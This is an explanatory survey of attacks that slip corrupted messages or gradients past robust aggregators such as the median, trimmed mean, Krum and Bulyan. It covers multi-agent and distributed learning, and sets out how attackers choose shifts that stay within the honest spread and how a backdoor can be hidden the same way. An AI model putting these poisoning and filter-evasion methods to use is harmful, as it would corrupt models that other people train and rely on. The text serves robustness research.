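# Adversarial messages that stay within the normal spread of honest teammates' messages

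## Teams that combine messages, and filters that reject outliers

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, by trial and error, to act in one environment. In its cooperative form, the agents work for a single team reward and often send each other messages, since each agent sees only part of the environment. An agent that receives many messages needs a rule for combining them into one vector. If it averages them, one faulty or hostile sender can spoil the result, so researchers have turned to rules from robust statistics, such as the median, that give little or no weight to values far from the rest. An attacker who knows this can send messages that differ from the honest average by no more than honest messages usually differ from one another, which leaves the rule no outliers to reject.

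### The team and its messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, set out a standard model. A team has N agents. At each time step agent i gets a partial observation of the environment, adds it to its own history τᵢ, sends a message (a number or a vector of numbers) to every other agent, and receives N − 1 messages back. It then picks an action with a policy πᵢ, a function, usually a neural network, that takes both the history and the incoming messages:

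$$a_i = \pi_i(\tau_i, \mathbf{m}_{\to i})$$

Every agent gets the same reward $r^{(t)}$ at step t, and the team tries to maximise the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r^{(t)}$, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent two policies, one for acting and one for writing messages, with a communication protocol between them that merges incoming messages into a single input before the agent chooses an action. The aggregator is part of this protocol and need not be a fixed formula. In TarMAC, a widely used baseline, a learned attention mechanism sets the weight of each incoming message. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) uses TarMAC as the undefended case because TarMAC contains no robust technique.

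In *BARD-MARL* (2026), Murimi simulates traffic grids of 25 and 100 intersections in which every traffic light is an agent. Each light observes its own traffic, receives information from neighbouring lights through a learned communication network, and chooses a signal phase. The reward depends on congestion across the grid. After training, Murimi corrupts 10, 20 or 30% of the lights and hides which ones. Some get inverted queue readings, so the information they pass on is also wrong, and others stay in one phase regardless of traffic.

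The traffic lights exchange information about the road at run time, after their policies are fixed. These run-time messages carry observations, or features that a neural network has computed from observations. Other teams exchange messages while they are still learning, and these training-time messages carry the agents' parameters or gradients. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a team that exchanges training-time messages. Each agent keeps parameters for a value function, which estimates the discounted future reward from a given state, and for a model of the team's average reward. Each agent sees only its own private reward, so updating alone would pull its estimates towards that reward. After each update, the agent therefore replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', and over many rounds the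 agents approach a common estimate for the whole team.

A corrupted run-time message distorts what the receiver does at that step and whatever follows from it in the episode, but a corrupted training-time message changes the receiver's parameters and can still influence its behaviour long after the attacker has left.

Most of the robust aggregators come from distributed machine learning, in which many worker machines compute gradients on their own data and a central server combines the gradients to update one model. The workers correspond to the teammates, and the server to the receiver. The same formulas can be used on teammates' messages, but experimental results on gradients may not carry over, because gradients and teammates' observations vary for different reasons.

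### The rules for combining

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the messages that reach a receiver, each with d coordinates, and let f be the largest number of them that may be corrupted. The mean is

$$\text{mean}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i .$$

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that averaging messages fails against a single corrupted sender. If the attacker knows the other messages and wants the mean of all n messages to equal some vector U, it sends nU minus the sum of the others. The same method works on any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights. Sun and colleagues imagine a similar attack at run time, where an agent moves according to the average of the GPS coordinates it receives and an attacker can misdirect it just by sending extreme coordinates.

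The coordinate-wise median treats each number in the message separately. Its k-th coordinate is the ordinary median of the k-th coordinates received:

$$[\text{median}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_k = \text{med}\{[x_1]_k,\dots,[x_n]_k\}.$$

The resulting vector may match no message that anyone sent, since each coordinate can come from a different sender.

A trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate, but keeps more of the data. In the form that Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed, the receiver sorts the values, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. With f dropped from each end, and $x_{(1)k} \le \dots \le x_{(n)k}$ for the sorted values,

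$$[\text{trimmed mean}]_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(j)k}.$$

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, proposed a variant called the mean around the median, which averages the n − f values nearest the median. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual way of training neural networks.) Unlike cutting the extremes, which always removes f values from each side, this method can remove all f from the same side if the most distant values lie there.

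The geometric median looks at whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages:

$$\text{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y - x_i\rVert .$$

This point has no closed-form formula, so a receiver has to approximate it numerically. When each message is a single number, the point is the ordinary median.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one of the received vectors and discards the others. Their first thought was to choose the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the rest. Two colluding senders defeat that rule: one sends a vector far away, which drags the centre of the whole set with it, and the other sends a vector exactly at the displaced centre and wins. Krum avoids this by scoring each vector only on its nearest neighbours. The score of message i is

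$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where N(i) holds the n − f − 2 messages closest to $x_i$, and Krum returns the message with the lowest score. The guarantee needs 2f + 2 < n. Nothing ensures that the winner is honest. The proof limits how far a corrupted winner can lie from the true gradient, by comparing its score with those of honest vectors. A popular extension, MultiKrum, averages the m messages with the lowest scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after Krum appeared.

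Distance-based rules have a weakness when messages are long. A large error in one coordinate out of many thousands barely changes the distance between two vectors, so it can pass through Krum. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed Bulyan to narrow that leeway. It works in two stages, for which *FedGraM* (2025) gives a compact formula. The receiver first runs a base rule such as Krum again and again, each time moving one vector from the received set to a selection set, until it has selected n − 2f vectors. Then, in each coordinate k, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the β = n − 4f values closest to it:

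$$[\text{Bulyan}]_k = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{v \in M_k} v ,$$

where $M_k$ is the set of those closest values. The price is a larger team, because Bulyan tolerates at most (n − 3)/4 corrupted senders.

### Five messages, one of them wild

Suppose five neighbours report queue lengths to a traffic light. Four are honest and report 6, 10, 11 and 13 cars, so the honest average is 10. The fifth is corrupted and reports 100. The receiver allows for one corrupted sender (f = 1).

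| Rule | Result | How it comes about | Corrupted senders allowed among n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28 | 140 / 5 | none |
| Median | 11 | middle of 6, 10, 11, 13, 100 | fewer than n/2 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.33 | drop 6 and 100, average the rest | fewer than n/2 |
| Mean around the median | 10 | average the four values nearest 11 | fewer than n/2 |
| Geometric median | 11 | same as the median for single numbers | fewer than n/2 |
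| Krum | 11 | lowest score over two nearest neighbours | fewer than (n − 2)/2 |
| Bulyan | – | needs at least seven senders when f = 1 | at most (n − 3)/4 |

If the corrupted neighbour reports a million cars, the mean rises to 200,008 and every other result in the table stays the same. Including the corrupted report still raises the median slightly, from 10.5 for the four honest values to 11, because it adds a value above the middle. A report of 11 would have the same effect, so the attacker gains nothing against the median by reporting an extreme value instead of a modest one.

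### What the attacker may do

Researchers call a corrupted participant Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way. The attacker may control the teammate itself or only the channel that carries its messages. Sun and colleagues point out that an attack on the channel is hard to trace because the teammate whose messages are altered still acts normally.

In this threat model, an attacker corrupts fewer than half of the messages a receiver gets, and the receiver does not know which ones. The attacker can coordinate the corrupted messages so that they support one another.

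Sun and colleagues defend the first condition on practical grounds, since corrupting each extra channel takes the attacker more effort and raises the chance of discovery. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) also give a mathematical reason, with a proof, in *Fixing by Mixing*. If five of ten messages contain a 0, the other five contain a 1, and up to five may be corrupted, then either group could be the honest one. The messages' values don't show which group is honest, so no aggregator can guarantee a result close to the honest average in both cases.

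The sources differ on what attackers know and whether they coordinate. Xue and colleagues assume that malicious agents avoid communicating with each other to stay covert, and that they cannot inspect the networks they attack. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues assume that corrupted workers know the aggregator and every honest vector, and that they work together. This stronger assumption suits the study of shifted messages, since several identical shifted values can reinforce each other in a median or a nearest-neighbour count. It is unclear whether a real attacker could learn that much about a team at run time.

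### Honest spread, and why filters look for distance

Honest messages differ. Two traffic lights look at different roads, and two workers draw different samples of data. The honest spread measures this in each coordinate as a standard deviation. If H is the set of honest senders and $\mu_k$ their average in coordinate k, then

$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\left([x_i]_k-\mu_k\right)^2}.$$

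The honest queue reports of 6, 10, 11 and 13 have a standard deviation of about 2.55 cars. The false report of 100 is easy to remove because it lies about 35 standard deviations from their average.

All the robust rules above use distance as a stand-in for dishonesty, because there is little else to use when the receiver has only the current numbers and no way to check them. Blanchard and colleagues say Krum is meant to rule out vectors "that are too far away." The attacks of that period did send vectors far from the honest ones. Xie and colleagues describe one that replaces some gradients with the sum of all gradients times a large negative number. In another test, they replaced 6 of 20 gradients with random noise of standard deviation 200. Plain averaging failed, while the geometric median and the mean around the median performed as if there had been no attack.

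These attacks were so large because their designers assumed that small errors would be harmless, since training by stochastic gradient descent copes well with a little random noise and can even benefit from it. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) identified this assumption in both earlier attacks and defences, and showed it was wrong by making small changes to many parameters, all chosen to push in a harmful direction. Such changes add up over many coordinates and many rounds, whereas random noise tends to cancel out.

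Yin and colleagues had warned in 2018 that corrupted machines sending moderate values are hard to detect and can still cause a significant loss. Allouah and colleagues later stressed that the wider the honest inputs spread, the more easily a receiver mistakes a corrupted one for an honest outlier. In multi-agent learning, Lee and Panagou similarly criticize trimmed means, which several training-time methods use, because corrupted messages that stay inside the accepted range still bias the result.

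The queue example shows how this can happen. Suppose the corrupted neighbour reports 13 cars instead of 100. That is 3 above the honest average of 10, and closer to it than the honest report of 6. The mean becomes much more accurate, falling from 28 to 10.6, but two of the filters do worse than they did with the report of 100. The mean around the median rises from 10 to 11.75, because the receiver now keeps the false 13 and discards the honest 6. Krum's result rises from 11 to 13, because the false report matches an honest one and Krum favours reports that have others close by.

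An error of two or three cars may not matter to a traffic light, but in other settings a small error can reverse a decision. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with three honest gradient values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two corrupted values of −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is within the honest range but has the opposite sign from the honest average, so a learner that follows it steps in the wrong direction. The corrupted values in this example are far from the honest ones, and a better filter might remove them. It is harder to determine how much harm an attacker can do when the corrupted messages are close to the rest.

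## How the attack on distributed learning chooses its shift

In 2019 Baruch and colleagues worked out how far a corrupted worker in distributed learning can move the numbers it sends before a robust aggregator discards them. Their attack, which later papers call A Little Is Enough, or ALIE, sets a single shift factor z from the number of workers and the number of corrupted ones. Every corrupted worker sends the same vector, which lies z standard deviations from the honest average in every coordinate.

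Of the n workers, f are corrupted. In each round, every worker sends the server newly trained parameters instead of gradients, and the attacker replaces what the corrupted workers send. Most later tests use federated learning, which has the same structure except that the workers, usually called clients, are separate devices or organisations that keep their data private.

### From head counts to a shift factor

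The attack targets the median, because the trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues studied averages the n − 2f values closest to it. The corrupted values are fewer than half, so they can't fix the median alone. They can if enough honest values happen to lie even further out on the same side. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker lets the corrupted workers train normally and uses their results to estimate a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each coordinate k.
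2. It counts how many honest workers must lie beyond the corrupted value to complete a majority: $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$.
3. It looks up the largest z for which $\Phi(z) < (n-s)/n$, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal population below the mean plus z standard deviations.
4. Every corrupted worker sends $\mu_k + z\,\sigma_k$ in every coordinate.

Because of the first step, the attacker does not need to see any honest message. This depends on all workers drawing their data from the same distribution, so that the corrupted workers' own results are a fair sample of everyone's. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues asked how large this sample must be, and noted that the paper did not specify whether the corrupted workers in its experiments had access to the others' data.

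The paper's worked example has 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers whose values lie beyond the shifted value. Since 48/50 is 0.96, the normal table gives z = 1.75. If two honest values lie above the shifted one, the corrupted workers' 24 identical values take places 3 to 26 in the sorted list, which include the two middle places that determine the median.

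This calculation, from the February 2019 preprint, divides by all 50 workers, although only the 26 honest workers' values can fall beyond the shifted value. The NeurIPS version appears to correct this. A reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues writes the fraction as (n − f − s)/(n − f), and *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) uses the same fraction when it restates the attack. With this fraction, the example gives 24/26, or about 0.923, and z falls to about 1.43.

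The smaller figure, z = 1.43, is better founded. At z = 1.75, an average of one of the 26 honest workers lies beyond the shifted value, and the chance of at least two is about 28% in any one coordinate. At 1.43, the average is two and the chance is about 60%, which is still short of the "high probability" stated in the preprint. When fewer than two workers lie beyond the shifted value, the attack is weakened only a little, because the highest honest values just below the shifted one then help set the median.

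The shift factor depends strongly on how many workers the attacker controls. The table gives the factor under both versions of the formula for the paper's example and for three combinations from later experiments.

| Workers | Corrupted | Honest workers needed beyond the shift | z, dividing by all workers | z, dividing by honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
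| 50 | 10 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |

An attacker with 2 of 10 workers needs half of the honest values to lie beyond its own in the direction of the shift, so it cannot move away from the average. If the attacker stays two workers short of a majority while the total grows, the shift z rises, because a larger group has more honest values far from the average.

### Why Krum picks the shifted vector

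Baruch and colleagues designed the shift to attack trimmed means, then found in experiments that the same vector also worked against Krum. They explain that with tens of thousands of parameters, even the best honest worker sends a vector with some values far from the average. The shifted vector deviates only moderately in every coordinate, so its total distance from the others can be small.

A rough calculation shows when this works. Let S be the sum of the honest variances over all coordinates, and suppose the coordinates vary independently. The squared distance between two honest vectors is then about 2S, since each contributes its own random deviation. The squared distance between the shifted vector and an honest one is about (1 + z²)S. For z below 1 this is less than 2S, so the shifted vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another.

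The corrupted workers lower the shifted vector's score further by all sending identical copies of it. With 51 workers, 10 corrupted and z = 1, Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. A shifted vector has nine copies at distance zero and 30 honest neighbours at about 2S, for a score of 60S. An honest vector has 39 neighbours at about 2S, for a score of 78S, so Krum returns a shifted one. When z is well below 1, the attacker doesn't need the copies, which is consistent with the paper's remark that a single worker sending the shifted vector is enough against Krum.

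The model is only a rough guide to real networks. With 12 corrupted workers and z = 1.5, the shifted vector's score in the model is 84.5S and an honest vector's is 74S, so Krum, which picks the vector with the lowest score, should pick an honest one. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum still picked the shifted vector in this setting.

Bulyan inherits the problem because it uses Krum to build its selection set. With 51 workers, 12 of them corrupted, that set has 27 vectors. If all 12 corrupted vectors get in, their share rises from 24% to 44% (the paper puts it at up to 48%), and only two honest values have to lie beyond the shifted ones for a shifted value to be the median. Bulyan then averages just the three values nearest the median in each coordinate, and if the median is a shifted value, all three are.

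### What the shift did to image classifiers

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on two image datasets. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a small network with about 80,000 parameters, which reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack. For CIFAR10, colour photographs in ten classes, they used a convolutional network with about a million parameters, which reached 59.6%. They split the training data among 51 workers. All accuracies are the highest the model reached in any round, which slightly overstates how well the defences work.

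To find out how large a shift training can absorb, they first shifted every worker's parameters, with no defence in place.

| Shift factor z | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy (%) | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR10 accuracy (%) | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

A shift of half a standard deviation was enough to halve the accuracy on CIFAR10. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much the workers' gradients vary. On an easy task, the gradients soon point in similar directions, so σ is small and so is any shift measured in σ. The gradients vary more on CIFAR10, so the attacker can make a larger shift.

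They then corrupted about 20% of the CIFAR10 workers and set z to 1. The paper gives the losses as percentages, which must be relative to the original accuracy, since a model with 59.6% accuracy can't lose 66 percentage points. The last column converts them.

| Aggregator | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | 20% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
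| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |

Krum's 20% nearly matches the 20.9% in the earlier table, where every worker was shifted by one standard deviation. This would be expected if Krum returned the shifted vector in almost every round, because the honest workers would have no influence in those rounds. Krum also lost 33% of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers were corrupted.

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. On MNIST, with 12 corrupted workers and z = 1.5, the average moved by only about 0.36σ per round and accuracy barely fell. The other three rules ranked in the same order as on CIFAR10. Baruch and colleagues don't recommend averaging, since a single extreme vector defeats it. They point out that an attacker unsure of the server's rule could have one corrupted worker send such a vector and the others send the shifted one.

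Both tests used a z of 1.5, much larger than the formula's maximum of 0.60 for 12 corrupted workers out of 51. Baruch and colleagues chose 1.5 to stay a little below the 1.75 of their example, but almost half of the workers in that example are corrupted. The larger value makes sense against Bulyan, whose selection set can be almost half corrupted. Against a trimmed mean of all 51 values, a shift of 1.5σ would usually lie well away from the median, which may partly explain why the trimmed mean did better. The experiments show that shifts of 1 to 1.5σ do damage, but they don't test the formula.

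The same range can also hide a backdoor, a change that makes the model misclassify inputs carrying some trigger while it works normally on the rest. The attacker starts from the average parameters and trains the model on the backdoor with the loss

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{k}\left(\frac{\text{new}_k-\text{old}_k}{z\,\sigma_k}\right)^2 ,$$

where α sets the weight of the backdoor. The second term penalises changes that are large relative to the honest spread, and the attacker finally clips every parameter to within zσ of the average. With z and α both at 0.2 and a bright square in the corner of the image as the trigger, Krum and the trimmed mean let the backdoor into the MNIST model completely. All the test images with the square came out as the attacker's chosen digit, and accuracy on normal images fell by less than one point. On CIFAR10 the trigger worked on 81%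 of images under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum, at a cost of 4 and 7 points of normal accuracy. Under plain averaging it worked on 37% of the MNIST images and 7% of the CIFAR10 ones.

The published abstract of Baruch and colleagues adds a third dataset, CIFAR100, and reports that less than 25% of the workers can cut accuracy by 50% on all three. The NeurIPS reviewers liked the idea but found the evidence thin. One objected to the small datasets and the single fixed system. The same reviewer also objected to the claim of beating all existing defences, because the attack had not been tested against DRACO, a 2018 method that has workers compute redundant gradients.

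### Attacks that also choose a direction

The basic attack adds zσ with the same sign in every coordinate, regardless of the direction of training. Three other groups choose the direction more deliberately, and each chooses the size differently.

In *Fall of Empires*, also from 2019, the attacker sends −ε times the average of the honest gradients. This attack, which the paper calls inner-product manipulation, aims to make the inner product of the aggregate and the true gradient negative. A negative inner product means that the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions, so the server's step tends to increase the error it is meant to reduce. The right ε depends on the aggregator.

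The attacker should use a large ε against the median. If just under half of the values lie far out on the wrong side, the median is the honest value nearest to them. The paper proves that with 25 workers, 12 of them corrupted, the expected median points the wrong way whenever every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29σ. This condition gets easier to meet during training, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in the workers' estimates remains.

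The attack needs a small ε against Krum. In the paper's example, six honest workers report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three corrupted workers all report −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and returns the value with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of each −0.1 are the other two corrupted reports and the honest reports of 0 and 0.02, which give a score of 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest average is about 0.22.

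In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, training with the median failed for positive ε and stalled when the corrupted workers sent zeros. Krum failed with ε up to 1 but withstood the attack at ε = 10. The theorem for Krum requires more than 52 honest workers at ε = 0.5, but the attack succeeded with 14, so the theorem's conditions are much stricter than an attacker needs. Unlike A Little Is Enough, the attack does not use σ. Its vector differs from the honest average by (1 + ε) times that average, so it stays within the honest spread only when the average is small compared with σ.

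*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice as an optimisation problem. The attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall in the current round without an attack, then tries to push the aggregate as far as possible the other way. To attack Krum, it starts from the model the server last sent out and moves every parameter by the same amount λ against the expected change. It sets λ to an upper bound and halves it until Krum, which the attacker runs on its own copy of the data, selects the result. The other corrupted workers send vectors very close to this one to make Krum more likely to select it.

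Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker sends values beyond the honest extremes. If it can't see the honest values, it estimates their mean and standard deviation from its own workers and sends values between 3 and 4 standard deviations from the mean. The trimmed mean discards these values, but it also discards equally many honest values from the other end, so the average of the rest still shifts. Because the attacker's messages lie outside the honest spread, a receiver that looked for outliers could find them.

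Fang and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST with 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted. The attacker saw only its own workers' data. Error rates rose from 0.11 to 0.75 under Krum, from 0.06 to 0.14 under the trimmed mean and from 0.06 to 0.28 under the median. When the corrupted workers instead sent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with the workers' own mean and standard deviation, error rates stayed within 0.01 of their usual values. These messages were as close to the average as honest ones but had no consistent direction.

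The attack also worked better when the attacker knew which aggregator was in use. On a simpler classifier, messages designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 0.14 to 0.70, but raised the trimmed mean's error only from 0.12 to 0.15. Messages designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, wanted attacks that would work without this knowledge. Their corrupted vector is

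$$x_{\text{mal}} = \bar{x} + \gamma\, p ,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the honest average, p a fixed direction and γ the size. They tried three directions: opposite to the average, opposite to the sign of the average in each coordinate, and minus the vector of standard deviations. The last of these is the direction of A Little Is Enough with the sign reversed, and there γ plays the part of z.

They replaced the head count with a limit on distance. In the min-max attack, the corrupted vector may be no further from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other:

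$$\max_{i}\lVert x_{\text{mal}}-x_i\rVert \le \max_{i,j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert .$$

The min-sum attack limits the total squared distance to all honest vectors, which may be no greater than the largest such total for any honest vector:

$$\sum_i\lVert x_{\text{mal}}-x_i\rVert^2 \le \max_i\sum_j\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 .$$

The attacker starts with a large γ and lowers it if the vector exceeds the limit or raises it if the vector is within the limit. The

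 steps get smaller each time, and the search ends when γ converges.

The table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR10, in percentage points, when the attacker corrupts 10 of 50 clients and can see the honest gradients. In the attack of Fang and colleagues, the attacker also had the advantage of knowing the aggregator.

| Aggregator | Accuracy without attack (%) | Baruch and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Min-max | Min-sum |
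|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 9.9 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6 | 20.5 | 12.6 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 33.8 | 12.3 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5 | 20.7 | 12.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that A Little Is Enough lags because it adds too little noise. The head-count formula supports this, giving a z between 0.25 and 0.47 for 10 corrupted clients out of 50. In the simple model with independent coordinates, the min-max and min-sum limits both allow z to reach about 1 along the direction of the standard deviations, however few clients the attacker controls. The head-count formula limits the shift to values that could still be the median, which is a stricter condition than most aggregators impose.

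The newer attacks weren't always stronger. With Krum and a different network on CIFAR10, A Little Is Enough lowered accuracy by 24.1 points and min-max by only 9.7. On Purchase, a dataset with 100 classes, the small shift from A Little Is Enough raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points. The authors think the added noise acted as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

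An attacker that knew the aggregator could tune γ to it. This raised the loss from 41.6 to 45.8 points under the trimmed mean and from 30.1 to 43.6 under Krum, where the model did no better than random guessing.

### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Researchers kept the formula μ + zσ as a standard test but mostly stopped computing z from the number of workers. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the computed value was ineffective when the clients were a small, fixed group of organisations, so it sets z slightly above 1 by hand, based on the damage the attack did to an undefended system. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) fixes z at 1.5 with 30% of the workers corrupted. In its MNIST tests, Krum and the trimmed mean lost much of their accuracy after the first iterations, while the paper's own method held steady. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for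 Robust Federated Learning* (2024) makes the test harder by searching a grid at every step for the most damaging factor, for both the shifted vector and inner-product manipulation.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the attacks as tests. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) includes the shifted vector among its tests, and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) uses it alongside inner-product manipulation. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), workers save bandwidth by sending only a random selection of coordinates, and the server combines them with a trimmed mean. The paper adapts the attacks to this setting by having each corrupted worker draw its own random selection and alter only those coordinates.

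Krum was still among the weakest rules in February 2026. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) tests clients that jointly learn to give prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. The A Little Is Enough attack degraded several robust aggregators, Krum and MultiKrum the most. The paper's own method shares only 20% of the model's coordinates per round, and its intervals contained the true answer at close to the intended rate. The paper doesn't claim that this method would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

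*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports much less damage. The experiments trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, whose data differed so strongly that some had examples from only a few of the ten classes. Each round used 10 clients, and the results below are for two attackers. One attack, which the paper calls min-max, sends μ − cσ for a constant c. It has no distance limit like Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's, so it is A Little Is Enough with a minus sign. The figures are accuracies averaged over all training rounds.

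| Aggregator | No attack (%) | μ − cσ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| MultiKrum | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| Bulyan | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| Median | 48.0 | 45.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 51.8 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 56.4 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 48.7 |

SpectralKrum, the paper's own rule, runs Krum on vectors compressed to the directions in which past aggregates varied most. SpectralKrum and Bulyan were both more accurate under attack than without it, which suggests that differences of a few points are partly chance. Krum's accuracy had little room to fall, because following one client whose data cover only a few classes produces a poor model even when every client is honest.

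The small losses are surprising in one respect, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that all the attacks they tested did more harm as clients' data became less alike. But they also found that attacks weaken when the server samples only some of the clients in each round, because the sample may include few or none of the attacker's messages. When the server sampled 10 of the 50 clients per round, the loss that A Little Is Enough caused under the median fell from 20.7 points to 4.1. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the effect of such attacks on production federated learning was not fully understood.

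Tripathi and colleagues tested another attack against the same aggregators. It estimated the directions in which honest updates usually vary and steered the model mostly along those. With the same two attackers among ten clients, it cut the geometric median's accuracy from 57.8% to 39.6% and the coordinate-wise median's from 48.0% to 35.7%.

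## What changes when the shifted vectors are teammates' messages

Baruch and colleagues' attack relies on several features of distributed learning. All the workers estimate the same gradient, the attacker controls enough of them to measure how much the estimates vary, and small errors add up over many rounds. Teammates' run-time messages share few of these features. Some of the differences help the attacker, while others make the attack harder.

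### Why honest messages differ

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, write down the usual model of gradients. If ∇f(x) is the true gradient at parameters x, honest worker i computes an estimate $g_i(x)$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i(x)] = \nabla f(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert g_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2 .$$

The workers' gradients differ from the true value only because each worker draws a random sample of data, and larger samples would bring the gradients closer together. The head-count formula for z also assumes that the errors are normally distributed, which is only sometimes reasonable even for gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues consider it reasonable for standard image recognition with large batches, but they expect the distribution to have several peaks when batches are small and heavy tails in language tasks.

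Teammates' messages usually have no single true value to estimate. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) describes teams trained with one encoder shared by all cooperative agents. The encoder is a neural network that turns an agent's local observation into its message. Two agents with the same view would send the same message, so the spread of honest messages comes from differences in what the agents see. More data would not shrink this spread, and shrinking it would be undesirable because these differences are the reason for communicating.

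In some cases, though, teammates' messages are noisy samples of one quantity, much like gradients. Sun and colleagues simulate ten distributors who supply 300 buyers with the same underlying demand. At each step, every buyer picks a distributor at random, and the distributors tell each other what demand they observed. In another of their games, nine agents search for food with short-range sensors and share what they sense. Their messages differ because the agents are in different places.

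Learned messages can also be far from normally distributed. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016) introduced CommNet, in which agents broadcast continuous vectors, and examined the vectors that up to ten simulated cars sent each other at a junction. Most were close to zero, as if the cars were silent, and the others formed distinct clusters. In a test with only two cars, three of these clusters appeared consistently when one car was at a particular place or pair of places, and the other car tended to brake.

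Suppose nine teammates are silent and send 0, while a tenth sends a warning coded as 10. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the honest warning lies three standard deviations from the average, and a median or a trimmed mean discards it. A false message one standard deviation above the average would be 4, which no honest teammate sends. For messages like these, the number of standard deviations from the average is a poor measure of how ordinary a message looks. Karimireddy and colleagues give a starker example in which an odd number of honest values are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The median and Krum then always return +1 or −1, although the expected value is 0.

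A message coordinate can be skewed as well. In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023), three agents averaged the messages they received, and learned values that followed an exponential curve in one coordinate and a logarithmic curve in another. With this encoding, the average of two messages kept all the information the agents needed. A receiver that distinguishes averages this finely could mistake a slightly shifted average for that of two quite different messages.

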